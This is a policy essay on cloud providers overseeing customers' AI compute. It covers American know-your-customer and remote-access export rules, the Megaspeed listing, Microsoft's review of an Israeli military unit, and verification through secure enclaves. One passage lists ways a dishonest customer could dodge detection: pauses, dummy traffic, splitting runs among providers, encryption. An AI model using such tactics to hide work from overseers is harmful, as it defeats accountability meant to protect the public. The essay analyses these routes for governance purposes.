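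The US government adopted part of the idea. The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to make providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the department had finalized it. The identification requirement was also based on a January 2021 order, which the revocation didn't affect, so the department could still revive it.

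A more recent bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, is much milder. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A provider that doesn't want to lose a large customer could choose not to report.

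### What a provider can see

Without opening a customer's files, a provider knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long. It can also measure how much electricity each server draws and how much data crosses each connection.

These measurements give clues about the work. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks. The chips exchange a lot of data with one another but very little with the outside world, and the run saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. The load on a service that answers users' requests rises and falls with the time of day. The service splits its work among many small groups of chips, and little data passes between the groups.

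Heim and colleagues conclude that this information "likely makes it possible" for providers to develop ways to recognise a large training run and measure its size. This judgement about feasibility is much weaker evidence than a detection rate measured on real customers. They also list robustness to evasion among the remaining problems.

Training and inference can be hard to tell apart even when customers are honest. Many developers now train a model partly on its own attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is inference. In the INTELLECT-2 training run, separate machines around the world generated text while others updated the weights. The owner of a machine generating text would have seen a computer answering requests. Inference can also look like training. When a company summarises a million documents overnight, its chips run steadily with hardly any users.

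A dishonest customer could add pauses, send meaningless traffic or divide a run among several providers. Each of these slows the work or costs money, but a state might accept that.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, 10 of which are secretly training models they should have reported. A test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The provider would have good reason to ask every flagged customer what they are doing, but not to cut off their service.

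Even with very good measurements, providers can't answer some questions. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't establish which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. A stolen model would also draw the same power as a licensed copy. Providers can therefore judge the size of a job much better than its purpose.

### The American rule on remote access

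Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. As Chinese demand for imported chips fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, responded with an interim final rule, a type of regulation that takes effect while the public can still comment on it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November 2026 and the end of the comment period as 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

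#### Who needs a licence

A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same rule applies if the centre's customers are from Macau or from 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. A customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters or those of its ultimate parent are in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer counts.

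The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of each number. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. Exceeding the limit therefore takes 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. National Law Review calculates that 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips would also be enough.

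WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much to a customer without a licence. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 21 times as many H100s as the new limit allows.

Egan and Heim's threshold counts all the operations a customer performs over time, while BIS's counts the computing capacity available to the customer. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for one day would be far over BIS's limit, but one that rented 757 for a year would stay under it and get about 28 times as much computing done. Even so, 757 H100s would take more than four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is a serious obstacle to training a leading model in one place.

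It is much less of an obstacle to running a stolen model, which may take only a few servers. Egan and Heim's proposal has the same gap because they designed it for model development and left model use for later research.

#### Linked data centres and customer checks

BIS adds together the capacity that all the covered companies receive at a data centre, so a developer can't stay below the limit by renting through several subsidiaries there. It also adds up capacity across data centres that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are far apart and connected only digitally.

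A developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. The 7,000 chips could together perform 10²⁶ operations in under six months at full speed, though long-distance training would take longer. Connecting the ten sites for one training run might make them count as linked data centres, but each company would see only its own part. Egan and Heim expected this kind of problem and wanted providers to share information, with government guidance on how to do so without breaking competition law.

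Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 B200s to a data centre in Japan, which rents 400 of them to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. Those 400 chips have a combined TPP of 14.4 million, so the sale needs a licence if the server maker knows about the arrangement. Under American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. The server maker therefore has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the server maker knew, unless the server maker can resolve the doubt before the sale.

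The data centre has duties as well. It would need a licence for the change if it bought the chips for Japanese customers and later rented the 400 to the Singapore company, even though the chips had not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the control also covers access through an intermediary. American companies operating data centres abroad are not exempt.

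BIS makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that online shops and social networks use. The exporter must report the arrangement, and the system can't be designed or used to generate anything new. A Chinese retailer could qualify for the exception and then use the same chips to train a language model. The data centre's operator would have to detect this from power use and network traffic, or check some other way.

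National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Their chips have not been exported, so a Chinese company renting thousands of them in Virginia would not trigger this control. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would have covered that company.

#### Other changes and the 90-day transition

BIS also introduced a separate licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how the chips will be used. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. At the same time, BIS withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export controls on model weights.

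Foreign data centres that already gave Chinese companies significant computing power had until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS will decide applications case by case.

### Does the department have the authority?

BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend those controls to remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and questions whether existing law supports everything in the rule.

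BIS's position is strongest when a company ships chips. The government already restricts exports according to how the buyer will use them, and the case of a seller that knows its chips will serve a Chinese developer is similar. The 90-day requirement is harder to defend. A data centre that has served the same customer since 2025 isn't shipping anything or changing how it uses its chips. WilmerHale also notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

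BIS also claims that part of the restriction dates from 2023, when companies began to need a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company based in China. BIS now interprets this as covering a data centre abroad if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of its computing power, and it invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and the claims are hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice, which many companies followed.

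Congress could settle most of the dispute about future cases. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. WilmerHale confirmed on 18 November that it had not become law.

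By early December another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, had a better chance of passing because congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. It also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

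### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that was a major NVIDIA customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset.

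American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which means they need a licence to buy anything under American export control.

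The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or might become involved in diverting chips. It did not say that any chips had been diverted, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. The listing is therefore weak evidence that chips reached China, though it shows that several government departments took the risk seriously.

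The listing's practical effect is also in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that it does almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying NVIDIA's chips, because the department left out a designation that would cover goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues, however, that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that the department will now normally refuse Megaspeed a licence. For the most advanced chips, this seems the better argument.

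Checks on remote customers can't solve the problem in this case. If a data centre's owner secretly sends its chips to China, its list of customers will still look respectable. Congress's defence bill would therefore also require a way to track where exported AI chips are or to monitor the stock. NVIDIA and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Eastland reports that NVIDIA has since announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its own tracking software, which would make the chip maker an overseer too.

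### Cost, privacy and power over customers

Egan and Heim wanted the threshold high enough to exempt most developers, and Heim and colleagues expected oversight to affect only a few very large customers. BIS's limit of about 760 H100s affects many more data centres, including those of neoclouds with small legal departments. The rule and its explanation run to 132 pages. A hyperscaler can spread the cost of compliance over many customers, so the rule may slightly increase the concentration that makes providers useful overseers.

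Foreign customers may also leave for providers in countries with fewer rules. Heim and colleagues therefore consider international adoption essential, and acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments. BIS can regulate some foreign providers because they use American chips, but it would lose this ability if customers switched to Chinese chips.

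The privacy objection applies even if nobody reads a prompt, because records of chips and hours can reveal when a company is about to release a model or whether a project has stalled. BIS's rule requires a data centre to give its chip supplier information about its customers, and the supplier may also do business with those customers' competitors. Heim and colleagues would limit records to essential information. This would help, but a customer has little control over the records once a government or a supplier has them.

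Making providers enforce the rules adds to the power they already have over their customers. Anthropic rents machines from Google and SpaceX, both of which also develop models. A provider with a legal duty to cut off suspicious customers could be too quick to suspect a rival, or too slow to suspect its largest customer. An independent appeals process would limit the risk of rivals being cut off unfairly, but not the risk of a provider being lenient with a customer it depends on for revenue.

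#### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Providers can enforce their own rules without a new law. In August 2025, the *Guardian*, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

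In May, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It opened a second review after the August report. In September, the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Smith said the reviewers had not looked at the customer's content. They used Microsoft's own business records, including accounts and internal messages. Those records showed that the ministry had used AI services, as well as storage in the Netherlands. This was consistent with the report, but storage records don't show whether large files contain phone calls or something else.

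The reviewers could confirm the suspicion because journalists had told them what to look for. Microsoft already had many of the same records but had not reached that conclusion. An overseer that sees only bills and traffic will often need someone else, such as a journalist or an employee, to alert it to possible misuse.

The decision also had limited effect. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands soon after the first article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Stopping a customer who can pay for another provider takes action by several providers or a government.

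### Hiding the work from the overseer

Microsoft's reviewers never opened the files, so their review would have been much the same if the files had been encrypted with a key that Microsoft didn't hold. Basic oversight is therefore possible even when a provider can't read anything in a customer's enclave, because the provider still knows who rents the server and for how long.

Secure hardware switches off debugging features that would help a provider recognise what a chip is doing. Homomorphic encryption would even make chip-hours misleading, because it can make a small job use as many as a large one. The provider also can't inspect the code and data, so it can't answer the harder questions about a customer's work.

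Heim and colleagues suggest that the customer could answer those questions by proving a statement about its work without revealing anything else. With secure hardware, the customer and the overseer would first agree on a checking program. The customer would run it in an enclave, where it would have access to the code and data but output only a short result, for example that the job fine-tuned an approved model for 1,000 steps. Remote attestation would show that the agreed program had produced the result. A cryptographic proof could replace the secure hardware, but it would require much more computation.

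Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. FlashProve's proofs of a model's answers and AFTUNE's spot checks of fine-tuning let a customer check a provider, but a provider or regulator could use similar methods to check a customer. Neither method covers the original training of a leading model. Heim and colleagues describe proofs of more detailed properties as a goal for further research.

An overseer also needs to know what else the customer ran, because a customer could provide a flawless proof for one harmless job while running a forbidden one on another server. The provider's bills can help, since they show how much computing the customer rented. A customer that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days has 720,000 chip-hours. If it proves what it did with 700,000 of them, at most 20,000 remain, enough to run about 28 chips for the month. The overseer would still need to be sure that the customer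 hadn't exaggerated how long its declared jobs took.

Secure hardware is more trustworthy in this role than when it protects a hospital's data from its cloud provider. The attacks on the memory bus require physical access to the server, which a remote customer doesn't have. The provider has access, but a provider that is honestly trying to check a customer's statement has no reason to forge it. However, a developer that owns its data centre, such as Google or SpaceX, could open its servers and tamper with the evidence about its own models. A government that wanted to rely on that evidence would need its own inspectors in the building.
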